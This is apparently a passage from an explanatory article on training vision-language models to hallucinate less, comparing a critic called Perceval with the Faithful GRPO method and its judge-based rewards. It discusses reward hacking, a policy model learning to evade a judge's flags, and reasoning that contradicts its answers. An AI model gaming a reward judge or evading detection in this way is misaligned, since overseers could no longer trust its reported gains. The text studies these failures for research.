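Perceval is partly protected against reward hacking because it removes at most a tenth of a token's credit and never adds credit for answers it judges favorably. The policy model therefore has less to gain from exploiting Perceval's errors than it would from exploiting an ordinary score. The higher benchmark accuracy also makes it unlikely that hacking alone explains the curve. But Perceval and the policy model both come from Qwen2.5-VL, and the curve would not show any misreadings they share.

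A stronger test would have people, or a model not used in training, count the true and false statements about the image in answers to new questions, before and after training. If Perceval's flags and the false statements both decreased, but the true statements did not, the improvement would be real. If only the flags decreased, the policy model would have learned to avoid detection.

### A check with a different judge

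In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on questions about spatial relations, rewarding only correct answers and correct format. Over 1,000 training steps, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of answers whose reasoning contradicted the final result also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%. By the end, only 72.7% of the model's sentences about the image were accurate.

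Their remedy adds three scores. A judge model checks whether the final answer follows from the reasoning, and whether each sentence about the image is true. A program also compares any regions that the VLM marks in the image with known ones. The sentence scores are step-level, but the method averages them into one score per answer, so it can't single out the false sentence as Perceval does. It normalises each score within the group, as GRPO does with rewards, and adds the results:

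A = A(task) + λ₁ × A(consistency) + λ₂ × A(true sentences) + λ₃ × A(regions)

Each score has a target, such as 95% for true sentences, and its weight λ grows while the average score is below the target and shrinks once it is above. The first two scores count only when the final answer is correct, because otherwise the policy model could earn them with careful descriptions that lead to wrong answers.

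Qwen3-VL-30B was the judge during training, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the final evaluation:

| | Plain GRPO | Faithful GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.2% | 67.2% |
| Accurate sentences about the image | 72.7% | 86.0% |
| Reasoning contradicts the answer | 26.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-5.4 had no part in the training, so the policy model can't have learned GPT-5.4's particular weaknesses. The 13-point gain in the share of accurate sentences is therefore much better evidence that hallucination fell than Perceval's curve is. The share rose on all seven benchmarks. On MindCube, the hardest, it went from 37.3% to 60.1%, so roughly two in five sentences about the image were still wrong.

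The drop in contradictions is a separate result, because the consistency judge is not given the image and counts an answer as consistent even if it follows from a hole that isn't in the image. The main ablation reports accuracy and contradictions but not sentence accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the 13 points came from the reward for true sentences.

GPT-5.4 is also a VLM, so it may misread some images in the same way as the training judge. The share of accurate sentences doesn't measure how much of the image the model described, so it can rise because the model makes fewer or safer claims. A count of true statements, like the coverage figures in the captioning studies, would rule out that explanation.
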